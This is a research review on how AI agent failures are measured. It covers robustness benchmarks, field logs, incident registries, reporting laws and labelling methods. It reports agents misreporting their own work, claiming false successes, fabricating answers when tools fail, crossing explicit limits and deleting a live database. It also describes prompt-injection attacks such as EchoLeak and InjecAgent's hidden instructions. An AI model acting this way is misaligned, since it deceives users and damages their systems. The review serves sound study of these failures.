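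Misleading tool descriptions, which badly hurt the small models in AgentRobustBench, also appear here. Hunyuan-3-High, a Tencent model, lost 21 points when a tool's description was false, compared with about 5 when a tool was missing or the list included a fake one. The 21-point drop comes from only 19 cases, so it amounts to about four tasks. The researchers also read 30 failures of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on tasks it had completed without the perturbation. In 27 of them, the agent never said that anything might be wrong, and it did not raise the possibility that someone had altered its instructions or tools in any of the 30.

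The tasks in *AgentPerturb* resemble real work, but the perturbations are not based on it. One language model chose and wrote them, and another checked that each task remained solvable. The first model was told to write changes that a careless agent would follow and a careful one would notice. That is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but nobody counted how often real procedures are out of date or how often real tool descriptions are false.

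### The suites compared

| Suite | What it perturbs | Where the list came from | Length of a run | Models | Check against field data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentRobustBench, by Zhou and colleagues | Wording, tool lists, tool metadata, first tool result | GitHub issues and published studies | One turn, plus a retry after runtime errors | Mostly small open models from 2024 and 2025; o4-mini (2025) | None |
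| *ReliabilityBench* | Requests and tool results | The author's list of plausible faults | About 2 to 5 tool calls | GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash (2024) | None |
| *AgentPerturb* | Requests, procedures, earlier conversation, tool descriptions | Researchers' 12 categories, filled in by a language model | Long tasks, up to 200 turns on Toolathlon | Ten models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 (2026) | None |
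| MCP-Injector, by Iannillo and colleagues | Tool results and delays | Shares of 13,824 public failure reports | Several steps, often only two tool calls | gpt-oss-20B and 120B (2025) | None of the results; the fault mix comes from reports |
| AgentCheck, by Mazumder and Lia | One tool response or tool description | Two earlier benchmarks and new scenarios | Up to 10 steps | Llama 3.3 (2024) to DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | None |
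| *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* | Tool results | Researchers' list of nine faults | Up to 20 steps | Llama 3.1 (2024) to DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | None |
| Kraishan | One tool result | Researchers' choice of three visible faults and one silent | 3 to 10 user turns | Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 models (2024 and 2025) | None |

No suite in the table compares its results with the failures of deployed agents, and all of them mostly inject faults that software can generate and score. The falls of 30 and 40 points in AgentRobustBench were measured on models that few companies would now choose for difficult work, so they are not reliable estimates for current agents. The results for gpt-oss and GPT-4o have the same limitation.

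Newer models do better on average but still make mistakes on silent faults. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, DeepSeek-V4 had the lowest fabrication rate of the four agents. It made up an answer in 5.5% of faulted runs overall, but in 27% of runs with partial data. Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered almost as often overall but fabricated more than three times as often. In *AgentPerturb*, more capable models tended to lose a smaller share of their score, but with ten models the trend was too weak to rule out chance. DeepSeek's Pro and Flash models differ by one point on the general capability index used in the study, yet Pro lost 4.4% of its score on the office tasks and Flash lost 46.6%.

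## Gathering field data and knowing its biases

Comparing any of these suites with real use requires records of real failures, and no single source has them all. A failure by the airline's agent may appear in the company's logs, a bug report or a newspaper, or it may leave no record that anyone looks at. Each source picks up some kinds of failure more readily than others, which statisticians call selection bias. Most sources also leave out the tasks that went well, so nobody can calculate exposure from them.

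| Source | Who can see it | Failures that tend to enter | Failures that tend to stay out | Is exposure known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private production logs | The company that runs the agent, and some suppliers | Errors with a code, and mistakes that a reviewer notices | Wrong results that look like successes | Yes, for that company |
| Sessions that users publish or share | Anyone, or researchers with access | Failures in hobby and open-source work | Failures in confidential work | Only within the collection |
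| Public bug trackers | Anyone | Repeatable faults with a clear symptom | Brief faults, and failures that users blame on themselves | No |
| Incident registries | Anyone | Severe, novel or embarrassing failures | Small failures, and those a company settles privately | No |
| Practitioner surveys | The researchers; readers see totals | Problems that teams remember and may discuss | Problems that no team has noticed | No |

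### Logs, shared sessions and bug trackers

Production logs are the best source on one company's failures, because they also contain its successes. But the logs don't label which runs failed. A timeout leaves an error code, but when an agent reschedules a customer for the wrong Friday, the log shows successful tool calls and a polite closing message. Sometimes the evidence arrives much later. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed runs an agent that prepares requests for insurance approval, and the team learns of mistakes through financial losses or delays to patients' approvals. To find such failures, a company has to link its traces to later records such as complaints and refunds.

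Somebody also has to choose which traces to read. Among the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed, those that used a language model to judge responses also used human reviewers. The experts got the responses about which the judge was unsure, plus a random sample of the rest. The random sample is what makes an estimate of the failure rate possible. Suppose the judge flags 200 of the airline's 10,000 monthly tasks. Experts read all 200 and find 60 failures, then read 100 of the other 9,800 and find three. They have seen 63 failures in 300 traces, or 21%, but that figure mostly reflects what the judge flagged. Each unflagged trace they read stands for 98 tasks, so the estimate for the month is

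$$60 + 3 \times 98 = 354$$

or about 3.5% of tasks. Three failures in 100 is thin evidence, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 9%. Still, the airline can make the correction and calculate the range because it knows how it chose the traces. Nobody knows the chance that a given failure will reach a bug tracker or a newspaper.

Some users of coding agents publish their sessions or let researchers study them. These collections include successes, so researchers can count how often a condition occurs within them. However, the sessions come disproportionately from people who can share them freely, such as open-source programmers. A bank employee, for example, usually has no right to publish a session that contains the bank's code. WildChat, a large public collection of conversations that ChatGPT users agreed to share, has the same limitation and contains chats rather than agent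 sessions.

Public bug trackers over-represent faults that a maintainer can reproduce. This suits ordinary software better than agents, which may fail the same request only one time in twenty. A maintainer who tries the request once and succeeds may close the report. Many projects also ask people to report security problems privately, at least until there is a fix. Reports also increase with the number of users, so a popular agent can collect more reports than a worse one with few users.

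### What practitioners can report

Pan and colleagues took their 86 systems from 306 survey responses. All questions were optional, and only 31 of the 86 respondents described how they evaluate their agents. Of those, 74% used human review, 52% used a language-model judge and 42% used fixed rules. Many used more than one method.

Of the 20 interviewed teams, 15 had no benchmark set and therefore no laboratory score to compare with later failures. This helps explain why so little is known about how well tests predict failures. The other five built their own sets, one from scratch with expert labels and four from existing material such as test cases, logs and support tickets. These sets are specific to each company's work, and other companies can't easily reuse them.

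Seven teams described incomplete test coverage as a reliability problem, five described errors that grew with task complexity, and five described trouble connecting the agent to older systems. Because these are counts of teams, a team that had a problem twice counts as much as one that had it two thousand times.

The sample also favours successful deployments. Pan and colleagues wanted to learn what makes deployments work, and they recruited partly through their own professional networks. Company policy determined which teams could accept an interview. A company that had withdrawn its agent after poor performance would have had no deployed system to describe. Pan and colleagues acknowledge the participation bias and advise against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

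### Privacy and what redaction destroys

The airline's traces contain names, travel dates, contact details and perhaps passport numbers. A coding agent's traces can contain a company's source code, as well as passwords from any configuration file the agent prints. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 69% of deployed agents retrieved confidential data.

A user's consent may not cover everyone whose data is in a trace, or every use of it. A customer can agree to let the airline study her conversation, but the reservation the agent looks up may also list her travelling companions, who have not agreed. The same is true of people whose emails an office agent reads. Someone who lets a company use a trace to run its service has also not necessarily agreed to let it share the trace with a university.

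The usual remedy is to remove personal data before sharing the trace, but this can also remove the cause of the failure. Suppose the agent changed the wrong booking because two passengers were both called J. Martin. If software replaces every name with the same placeholder, the trace still shows the mistake but not the reason for it. Giving each person a consistent false name preserves who is who, but not that the two names looked alike. Redaction also hides a mistyped booking reference or a date in an unexpected format. In a case like PocketOS, blanking out the access token would hide that it worked in the live environment as well as the test one. Testers need these details to build a matching perturbation, so failures that depend on the exact text are the most likely to disappear from shared data.

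Even a company that could redact its logs perfectly would have reasons to keep them private. The logs reveal how its product works and which weaknesses remain unfixed, may belong partly to its customers under contract, and could serve as evidence in a lawsuit. Some teams Pan and colleagues interviewed have contracts that stop the model's provider from training on their users' data. The study relied on confidentiality agreements and published its results without identifying any company. Its researchers say they are now pursuing direct audits of deployed systems. An outside researcher could also send an analysis program to the company, which would run it on the full logs and release only totals. That protects the logs, but readers have to trust labels they can't inspect.

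### How selective reporting reverses an order

In the hypothetical airline example, rate limits caused 40 failures in a month and vague instructions caused 200. Suppose half the customers who hit a rate limit report it, because they see an error message they can paste into a form. Customers whose vague request led to the wrong change tend to think they explained themselves badly, so only one in twenty reports it.

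| Cause | Failures | Chance of a report | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| Vague instruction | 200 | 5% | 10 |

Someone who saw only the reports would conclude that rate limits were twice as common a cause as vague instructions, when in fact they were a fifth as common. If n is the number of failures from a cause and r is the chance that one of them produces a report, the expected number of reports is nr. The order of two causes A and B, where B is the more common, reverses whenever

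$$\frac{r_A}{r_B} > \frac{n_B}{n_A}$$

Here the left side is 10 and the right side is 5. More data doesn't help, since after ten months the airline would have 200 reports of one and 100 of the other.

Counts also depend on how people group reports. A maintainer who sees the same error message in 20 reports will merge them into one issue, but will keep the ten complaints about vague requests separate because they look unrelated. The tracker then shows one issue against ten, which happens to restore the right order but exaggerates the difference.

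### What gets into an incident registry

Incident registries collect failures that have become public, mostly through the press. Incident numbers in the AI Incident Database had reached 1697 by mid-September 2026. None of the five incidents then at the top of its front page involved an agent. Two concerned police officers who misused licence-plate readers, and one of those was an arrest from 2022 that editors had just added. A rise in entries can therefore come from editors adding older incidents rather than from an increase in failures.

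Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, combined the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC, another public registry of AI incidents and controversies. Together, the two held 3,754 records in June 2026. To check how much they overlapped, Wang and colleagues compared incidents with "agent" in the title. AIAAIC had 20, the AI Incident Database had 16, and only six were in both.

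Biologists use this kind of overlap to estimate the size of animal populations. The AI Incident Database had six of AIAAIC's 20 incidents, or 30%. If it also had 30% of all such incidents, its 16 would imply a total of about 53, compared with the 30 the two registries found between them. But the method assumes that being in one registry doesn't make an incident more likely to be in the other. Both registries depend heavily on the news, so a widely covered failure is likely to reach both, which makes the estimate too low. A failure that a company dealt with quietly has almost no chance of reaching either.

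Wang and colleagues searched the combined records for agent failures and kept 695, defining agents broadly enough to include chatbots and Tesla's Autopilot. They then screened a random 280 of the records excluded by the search and found 23 more that qualified. At that rate, the search had missed about 230 relevant records, or a quarter of the total. All 23 fit the 12 kinds of failure they had already defined. A registry may therefore be a decent guide to the kinds of public failure that exist, even when its counts are badly incomplete.

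The records often lack the facts most useful for rebuilding a failure as a test. According to Wang and colleagues, neither registry records how much autonomy the agent had, how many actions it took between the last human input and the harm, whether it had to pass an approval step, or whether anyone could undo the result.

### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) tried to supply some of these facts in *The Agent Incident Registry*. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, company disclosures, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. Merging duplicates left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. Every record needed a source they could retrieve and a quotation from it that supported the entry. They set aside another 52 leads that had no such source. One person assigned or settled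 the labels, and a second checked all of them but could see the first person's choices, so there is no measure of how often two people would independently agree.

The registry distinguishes realized harm, where somebody suffered a consequence, from a demonstration that harm was possible. Replit's coding agent deleted a live database, which counts as realized harm. EchoLeak counts as a demonstration because researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, but nobody documented harm to a customer.

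The main analysis covers the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action. Of these, 81 involved realized harm, or 24%. It would be easy to read this as the chance that an agent incident does damage, but the figure depends mostly on how the events became public. The pattern is clearest in the full set of 487 records:

| How the event became public | Records | Realized harm |
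|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability or threat disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

If security researchers had disclosed twice as many vulnerabilities, the share of records with realized harm would have fallen without any change in what happened to users. That share was 24% in the main analysis, where a single research website supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of them with realized harm. Without that site the share rises to 31% (81 of 261), and without the ten largest sources it rises to 40% (67 of 166). Kumar and colleagues present these figures to show how much the result depends on a few publishers, and don't claim that 40% is more accurate than 24%. A standard calculation that treats the records as independent gives a range of 20–29%. When the researchers resampled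 whole sources instead, the range widened to 15–38%, and even that describes only uncertainty within the collection.

The same problem makes the results on autonomy misleading. Realized harm appears in 8% of the records for assistants, 24% for semi-autonomous agents and 54% for fully autonomous ones, but the records also differ in kind. Attacks in real use and failures without an attacker account for 33 of the 59 records for fully autonomous agents, compared with seven of the 83 for assistants. Among failures without an attacker, harm occurred in all four cases for assistants, 16 of 17 for semi-autonomous agents and 13 of 16 for fully autonomous ones. Autonomy may well make agents more dangerous, but these records can't establish that.

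Researchers also can't calculate a failure rate from these records, as Kumar and colleagues emphasise, because nobody knows how many agents ran or how many tasks they completed. One record may describe a single lost database or an attack that reached thousands of people. The news seldom covers safeguards that worked, and for 390 of the 487 records the sources don't establish how the safeguards performed. Every record lists the tools available to the agent as "unknown", which is a serious gap for anyone trying to reconstruct a case like PocketOS. Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest that could have affected which events they collected and how they labelled them.

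### Auditing a benchmark against the registry

A list of public failures can still show what a test leaves out. Kumar and colleagues tried this on InjecAgent, a benchmark published in 2024 that tests whether agents obey instructions an attacker has hidden in the data they read. It pairs each of 17 tools a user might call with each of 62 attacks, making 1,054 cases. In every case, the tool's response contains the attacker's instruction.

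The registry sorts the parts of a system involved in an incident into 12 "surfaces". Kumar and colleagues matched 434 InjecAgent cases to enterprise assistants, 434 to browser agents and 186 to coding agents. The other nine surfaces, including agents' stored memories and multi-agent systems, have no cases. The matching takes some judgement, because all InjecAgent cases run in one generic harness and only the choice of tools distinguishes the three settings.

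The more important gap is that every case involves an attacker. The registry has 92 failures without an attacker, 87 of which caused actual harm, including agents that ran destructive commands or published things nobody had asked them to publish. But that count is too high for language-model agents. The registry's breakdowns imply that 44 of these failures involved physical systems without generative AI, and that in another ten the agent was not the one that acted. That leaves 38 failures by generative systems, 34 of them harmful.

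InjecAgent is designed to test attacks, so the audit doesn't expose a flaw in it. The audit shows that a company's agent could pass all 1,054 cases without the company learning anything about whether the agent would delete a database on its own initiative. Suites that inject timeouts or reword requests test agents without an attacker, but a timeout during a flight search gives an agent little opportunity to destroy anything. Kumar and colleagues recommend changing the workload, the state of the system, the agent's permissions and the means of recovery. They also warn against using the number of records on each surface to set priorities, since those numbers reflect what people chose to publish.

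### What reporting laws add

A legal duty to report could reduce selection bias, because companies would no longer choose which failures to disclose. But the laws in force in late 2026 cover few agent failures and make little information about them public.

*Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they occurred, within 15 days at most. An incident counts as serious because of its consequences, such as a death or serious damage to property. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the sections that classify systems as high-risk and set out their providers' main obligations. Those sections will apply from December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit assessment, and from August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical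 devices. Until then, Article 73 appears to bind almost nobody. Even afterwards, systems already on the market at those dates will mostly stay outside the rules unless their design changes significantly, and some agents, such as an airline's booking agent, may never fall under them.

act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. The chapter containing this duty has applied since August 2025, according to Holistic AI's *Article 113*. These developers may know little about what a customer's agent did with their model. Under both duties, the reports go to authorities. The amended Act requires the AI Office to publish its decisions on breaches and on the commitments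 companies offer, with the names of the parties, but these decisions record enforcement rather than incidents.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires them to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term covers four things:

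- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

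The PocketOS deletion would not qualify under the bill, since nobody was hurt and the damage was far below a billion dollars. Most near misses are also excluded. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments narrowed some of the bill's categories to incidents that cause harm.

Members of the public can also submit reports confidentially, through a portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. No one can obtain the developers' reports through the state's public-records law, but the Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised, aggregated annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first summary as due on January 1, 2027. The law requires the reporting form to include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description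 and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model, but not the trace, the agent's tools and permissions, or the number of tasks that ran without trouble.

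## Labelling real failures and finding the dominant causes

Logs and bug reports can show that an agent failed, but someone still has to work out why, and the answer depends a good deal on the method. Two teams could read the same thousand traces and report different main causes if one counted every error and the other counted only the error that made each run fail.

### The labelling procedure

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends that a team first read roughly a hundred of its own traces from start to finish, taking free-form notes on where each run went wrong, and then group the notes into five to ten categories. Jarmak acknowledges that the evidence for this method is limited and that the choice of a hundred is untested. A hundred failed runs are enough to find the common causes but not to rank the rarer ones. A cause behind 1% of failures has a 37% chance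 of not appearing in the sample, and one that appears five times could plausibly account for 2% to 11% of failures.

A random hundred of the airline's tasks would contain only about four failures, so the airline will want to draw extra traces from complaints and from runs that a judge has flagged. It then has to weight the causes, just as it weighted the failure rate. Suppose that, of the 60 flagged failures in the earlier example, 35 were tool errors and 15 were misread requests, while two of the three unflagged failures were misread requests and none were tool errors. Each unflagged failure represents 98 tasks, so the estimate for the month is 35 tool errors and 211 misread requests, whereas an unweighted count would give 35 and 17. Most of the 211 comes from just two unflagged cases, so the airline should read more unflagged traces before acting on that estimate.

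Another reason to include apparent successes in the sample is that they show whether an error is more common in failed runs. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) looked for a list of known failure types in both failed and successful runs. One type was "incorrect verification", in which an agent approves a wrong output. With the model GPT-OSS-120B, it appeared in 94% of failed runs but also in 50% of successful ones. Someone who read only the failures might have blamed it for nearly all of them. With Gemini-3-Flash, the figures were 66% and 14%, so the error distinguished failed runs from successful ones much better.

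The next step is to mark the decisive error in each failed run. Suppose a customer asks the airline's agent to move her to a flight next Friday. The agent sends a malformed lookup, gets an error message and corrects it. Then it searches the wrong Friday, books a flight and tells her that she is booked for the day she wanted. The wrong date is the decisive error, because the agent recovered from the malformed lookup and the false message resulted from the wrong date.

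In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) applied this rule to 170 failed runs. Their labellers marked every error and picked the earliest one from which the agent did not recover. In 44 runs of Magentic-One, a general-purpose agent for web and file tasks, they found 295 errors, compared with 107 in 81 runs of two other agents. Counting every error instead of one per run would have given Magentic-One 73% of the labels for these three agents, although it made up only 35% of the runs.

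Sometimes the trace doesn't contain enough information to identify the decisive error. If the airline's log omits what the flight search returned, nobody can tell whether the agent asked for the wrong date or the tool returned it. Jarmak advises labelling such a case "unresolved" and recording which missing observation would have resolved it.

Categories also have to come from the agent's own traces, because a list made for one kind of work may fit another badly. In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026) had language models derive failure categories from traces in six domains. When two domains' lists were combined, on average only 14% of the categories appeared in both. Their method calls for domain-specific categories, which guarantees some of this difference. Still, one of their categories, choosing the wrong kind of algorithm for a competition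 programming problem, would not help an airline label its agent's failures.

### Checking the labellers

At least two people should label some of the same traces independently. The share of traces on which they agree can be misleading when one label is very common, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each person assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. If two labellers each blame the agent in 90 of 100 runs and agree on 90 of the 100, chance alone would produce 82% agreement (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa is only 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. On 30 of the runs in AgentRx, three labellers reached a very high average kappa of 0.89.

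High agreement shows that people apply the categories consistently, but, as Cemri and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that the categories are correct. Three people who can read the conversation but not the harness's code may all blame the model for a harness bug like the one in Claude Code.

Barke and colleagues report that labelling a trace by hand took 20 to 24 minutes on average. A company with hundreds of failures a month will therefore want a language model to do most of the labelling, but it first has to compare the model's labels with human ones, category by category, because an overall accuracy figure can hide serious errors in one category. In 39 failed runs from τ-bench, a benchmark with simulated retail customers, the human labellers most often blamed an under-specified request (13 runs), meaning that the agent lacked information it needed. GPT-5 matched the human category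 in 47% of the 39 runs in the better of two set-ups, but it got none of those 13 right in either set-up, so a table of causes built from its labels would have missed the most common one.

Accuracy also depends on the length of the run. The AgentRx method found the decisive step in about 82% of runs of a cloud-operations agent, which typically had three steps, but in at most 36% of Magentic-One runs, which typically had 33. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave several judge models the same final responses, correct answers and failure definitions, and the judges still disagreed about some of the causes. Newer models may well label better, but a team still has to check the model it uses and, Jarmak adds, check again whenever it changes the definition of a category.

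### Why benchmark shares are not field frequencies

Several well-known failure taxonomies come from benchmark runs. MAST, an earlier project by a team overlapping with Cemri and colleagues, lists 14 failure modes in systems of cooperating agents, including incorrect verification and stopping too early. In *Aegis*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) labelled the first failed subtask in 142 failed runs from five benchmarks, ignoring errors the agent corrected. In 27% to 30% of the failures, depending on the model, the agent hadn't gathered the information it needed.

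These taxonomies are useful lists of what can go wrong, but their percentages depend on which tasks the benchmark designers wrote and how many runs the researchers took from each benchmark. In AgentRx, under-specified requests caused a third of the τ-bench failures and none of the Magentic-One failures. Safety policies and access restrictions caused a fifth of the Magentic-One failures and none of the τ-bench failures. Across all 170 runs, under-specified requests caused about 12% of failures. If Barke and colleagues had included twice as many τ-bench retail runs with the same mix of causes, the figure would have been 16%.

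A benchmark can also exclude a cause altogether. None of the six categories in *Aegis* covers a tool that is down. Benchmarks normally supply tools that work, so this omission doesn't show how often real tools are down.

### Misbehaviour in ordinary use at Meta

Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Wink*, studied a coding agent that thousands of Meta's developers use inside their code editor. They read hundreds of traces that developers had marked "Dislike" and derived a set of common misbehaviours. They then used a language model to look for each one in a random sample of 42,920 traces from five weeks of ordinary use. (The published percentages correspond to a total of 42,807.) Because the sample includes runs that went well, the results give the rate of each misbehaviour in ordinary use, not just its share of known failures.

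| Misbehaviour | Traces | Share of all traces |
|---|---|---|
| Did not follow instructions | 6,827 | 15.95% |
| Tool-call failure | 6,001 | 14.02% |
| Made unrequested changes | 2,833 | 6.62% |
| Got stuck in a loop | 2,232 | 5.21% |
| At least one of these | 12,499 | 29.2% |

The second row counts tool-call failures, which Nanda and colleagues define as cases where the agent repeatedly fails because of its own errors or unresponsiveness. For example, it may pass invalid arguments, call a tool that doesn't exist, or ignore an error message. A trace in which a server times out and the agent sensibly tries again doesn't count, so the row doesn't measure how often tools break.

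The order of the top two rows is also less certain than the table suggests. Nanda and colleagues required their classifiers to have a precision of at least 80%, which allows up to one flag in five to be a false alarm. If a fifth of the instruction flags were false and all the tool-call flags were right, the confirmed shares would be 12.8% and 14.0%, and tool calls would lead. Missed cases matter as well. If q is the share of traces that a classifier flags, P its precision and R its recall (the proportion of real cases it finds), the true share is

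$$\frac{qP}{R}$$

With a precision of 80% and a recall of, say, 60%, tool-call failures would affect 18.7% of traces.

Misbehaviour is also different from failure. An agent can loop for a while and still deliver working code, and a trace with none of the four problems can end in an unnoticed bug. The figures don't identify a decisive error either, because about 55% of the traces with an instruction problem also contained another kind of misbehaviour, and the counts don't show which came first.

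Some evidence suggests that the labels identify behaviour that matters to developers. Nanda and colleagues built a system that detects these misbehaviours and sends the agent corrective advice, then switched it on for half of live traffic for 15 days. Tool-call failures fell, and engineers had to intervene less often.

The mix of failures differs by model. Instruction problems appeared in 18.69% of traces with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 13.19% with Claude Opus 4.5. Loops appeared in 2.18% and 3.59% respectively, and tool-call failures in about 11% with both. Developers may have given the two models different work, which could account for some of these differences. Both models are now about a year old, and the proportions may have changed since.

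### What developers objected to

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 20,574 coding sessions from 1,639 repositories, using logs that developers had made public. They counted a failure only when the developer visibly objected to or corrected something. GPT-5.4 first extracted 29,896 possible episodes, then rejected 46% of them as unsupported in a second pass. This pass was needed because a manual check had found that GPT-5.4 sometimes flagged behaviour the developer had accepted, and sometimes blamed the agent on the basis of files or tool output missing from the log. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining 16,118 episodes and judged 93% of the sample to be genuine.

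The shares below add up to more than 100% because an episode can have several labels. The last two columns separate agents inside a code editor from agents that developers run from the command line.

| What went wrong | All episodes | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violated an explicit constraint | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Misread the developer's intent | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
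| Misreported its own work | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
| Issued a malformed command or tool call | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

In a typical constraint violation, the agent keeps asking for confirmation after the developer has told it to stop, or turns a small database change into a full migration. In a typical misread request, the developer asks for "pagination", meaning numbered pages, and the agent builds an endlessly scrolling page. Misreporting usually means that the agent claims a success that the developer then finds to be false.

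The study could hardly have detected most tool and infrastructure problems, so the last row is weak evidence that they are rare. A developer has no reason to object to a failed command that the agent quietly repairs. Where the log showed how an episode ended, agents had fixed about a fifth of the malformed operations themselves, compared with 3% of all episodes. Tang and colleagues also kept every developer message in full but cut long agent turns to between 500 and 5,000 characters, which can remove the error message that would explain a failure.

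Their list of causes has no category for an outage or a bug in the harness. Such a case would have to go under "cannot determine", which covers 26.85% of episodes, or under one of the causes that lie with the agent or the developer's instructions. The largest of these, at 36.49%, is failure to follow a clear instruction, which is also the default for cases that fit no more specific cause. Causes were also harder to label than symptoms. Two human labellers gave the same answer for 65% of causes and 79% of symptoms, and GPT-5.4 matched their agreed labels for 72% of causes and 84% of symptoms.

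In Meta's *Wink*, 48% of the traces with any misbehaviour contained a tool-call failure, while malformed operations make up under 3% of the episodes in Tang and colleagues' data. The two studies define these categories differently and cover different agents and developers, but much of the gap probably comes from how they detected failures. Meta's classifier read the agent's actions, whereas Tang and colleagues relied on developers' complaints. They acknowledge that developers tend to complain about broken rules and may fix small coding errors without mentioning them.

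In 90.5% of the 16,118 episodes, the only harm was wasted effort or lost trust. Eleven caused damage that was hard to reverse, and in most of those the agent crossed an explicit limit, for example by publishing a release without confirmation. An incident registry would be far more likely to include those 11 than the other 16,107.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per developer message fell. Constraint violations and misreporting grew as a share of the episodes, while faulty code and misdiagnosis shrank. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code more than obedience to a developer's rules, because a test suite can check the code automatically.

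### What bug trackers show

The ranking is very different in public bug reports. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) applied a single taxonomy to 397 failures described in research papers and 1,196 from GitHub. Failures of an external tool or API made up 26.3% of the GitHub cases and 2.8% of those in the papers, while planning failures made up 0.7% and 8.1% respectively. The researchers attributed 47.5% of the GitHub cases mainly to something outside the agent.

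They also compared their categories with MAST's and, by their matching, 63% of the GitHub cases belong to types that MAST doesn't include. A team that labelled its failures with MAST alone would have to leave most of them unlabelled or force them into categories about the agent's behaviour.

Li and colleagues stress that these differences reflect what each source makes visible, not how often failures occur. Their main GitHub search also ended in mid-2025, so many of the cases involve older agents. Deciding whether the agent or its surroundings caused a failure takes judgement as well. The user may see the same error message whether the agent invented a tool argument, which makes the agent responsible, or sent a valid request to a service that was down, which makes the service responsible. A second person who relabelled 150 of the GitHub failures agreed with the original labels on what was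 responsible with a kappa of 0.71, and on the specific type of failure with a kappa of 0.65.

Islam, Ayon and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, studied the problems programmers run into while building agents. They labelled 1,268 posts and code samples, most from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow.

| Type of bug | Stack Overflow | GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in the program's logic | 22.6% | 30.2% |
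| Problems with programming interfaces or libraries | 18.8% | 16.7% |
| Wrong configuration | 18.1% | 16.7% |
| Limits of the language model itself | 5.9% | 2.3% |

About 61% of the Stack Overflow bugs crashed the program. Many of these would never have reached a customer, because an agent that can't start with the wrong version of a library doesn't get released. The number of posts also peaked in 2023, soon after the first popular frameworks appeared. The figures describe the difficulty of building agents more than the reliability of finished ones. (The same pattern holds for people who run open language models on their own machines: Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, traced 71% of 705 reported failures to the software environment or the user's configuration.)

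### Bugs between the model and the harness

Some failures don't belong clearly to either the model or the software around it (the harness). Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, looked for bugs that appear only when the model responds in a particular way and the harness handles that response badly. For example, when the model wrote a commit message containing backticks, which are legitimate characters, the harness of Gemini-CLI, Google's command-line agent, passed the message to the operating system's shell. The shell treated the text between the backticks as a command and dropped it from the message.

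Chen and colleagues read 3,037 well-discussed issues from Codex, Gemini-CLI and the agent frameworks LangChain and CrewAI, and found 255 bugs of this kind (8.4%). This percentage isn't the share of agent failures that arise at the boundary, because the researchers had already dropped issues with little discussion, and puzzling bugs tend to attract comments.

| Model behaviour that triggered the bug | Issues |
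|---|---|
| Did not follow task instructions | 67 |
| Gave a tool unexpected arguments | 62 |
| Used a format the harness could not read | 49 |
| Took a valid action the harness could not manage | 23 |
| Invented an observation or action | 20 |
| Returned an empty response | 12 |
| Produced or retrieved too much text for the context | 11 |
| Used the name of a nonexistent tool or argument | 11 |

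In 108 of the 255 issues, or 42%, the result was wrong but no crash, error message or loop alerted the user. The proportion was 68% for Codex and 11% for LangChain, where 79% of the issues were crashes. Part of this difference comes from how each harness responds to the same mistake. When a model gave a tool unexpected arguments, LangChain crashed in 11 of 12 cases. Gemini-CLI often returned the error to the model instead, and 13 of its 29 cases became retry loops. Ranking these argument failures by symptom would make crashes the main problem for LangChain and loops the main problem for Gemini-CLI, although the model had made much the same mistake in both.

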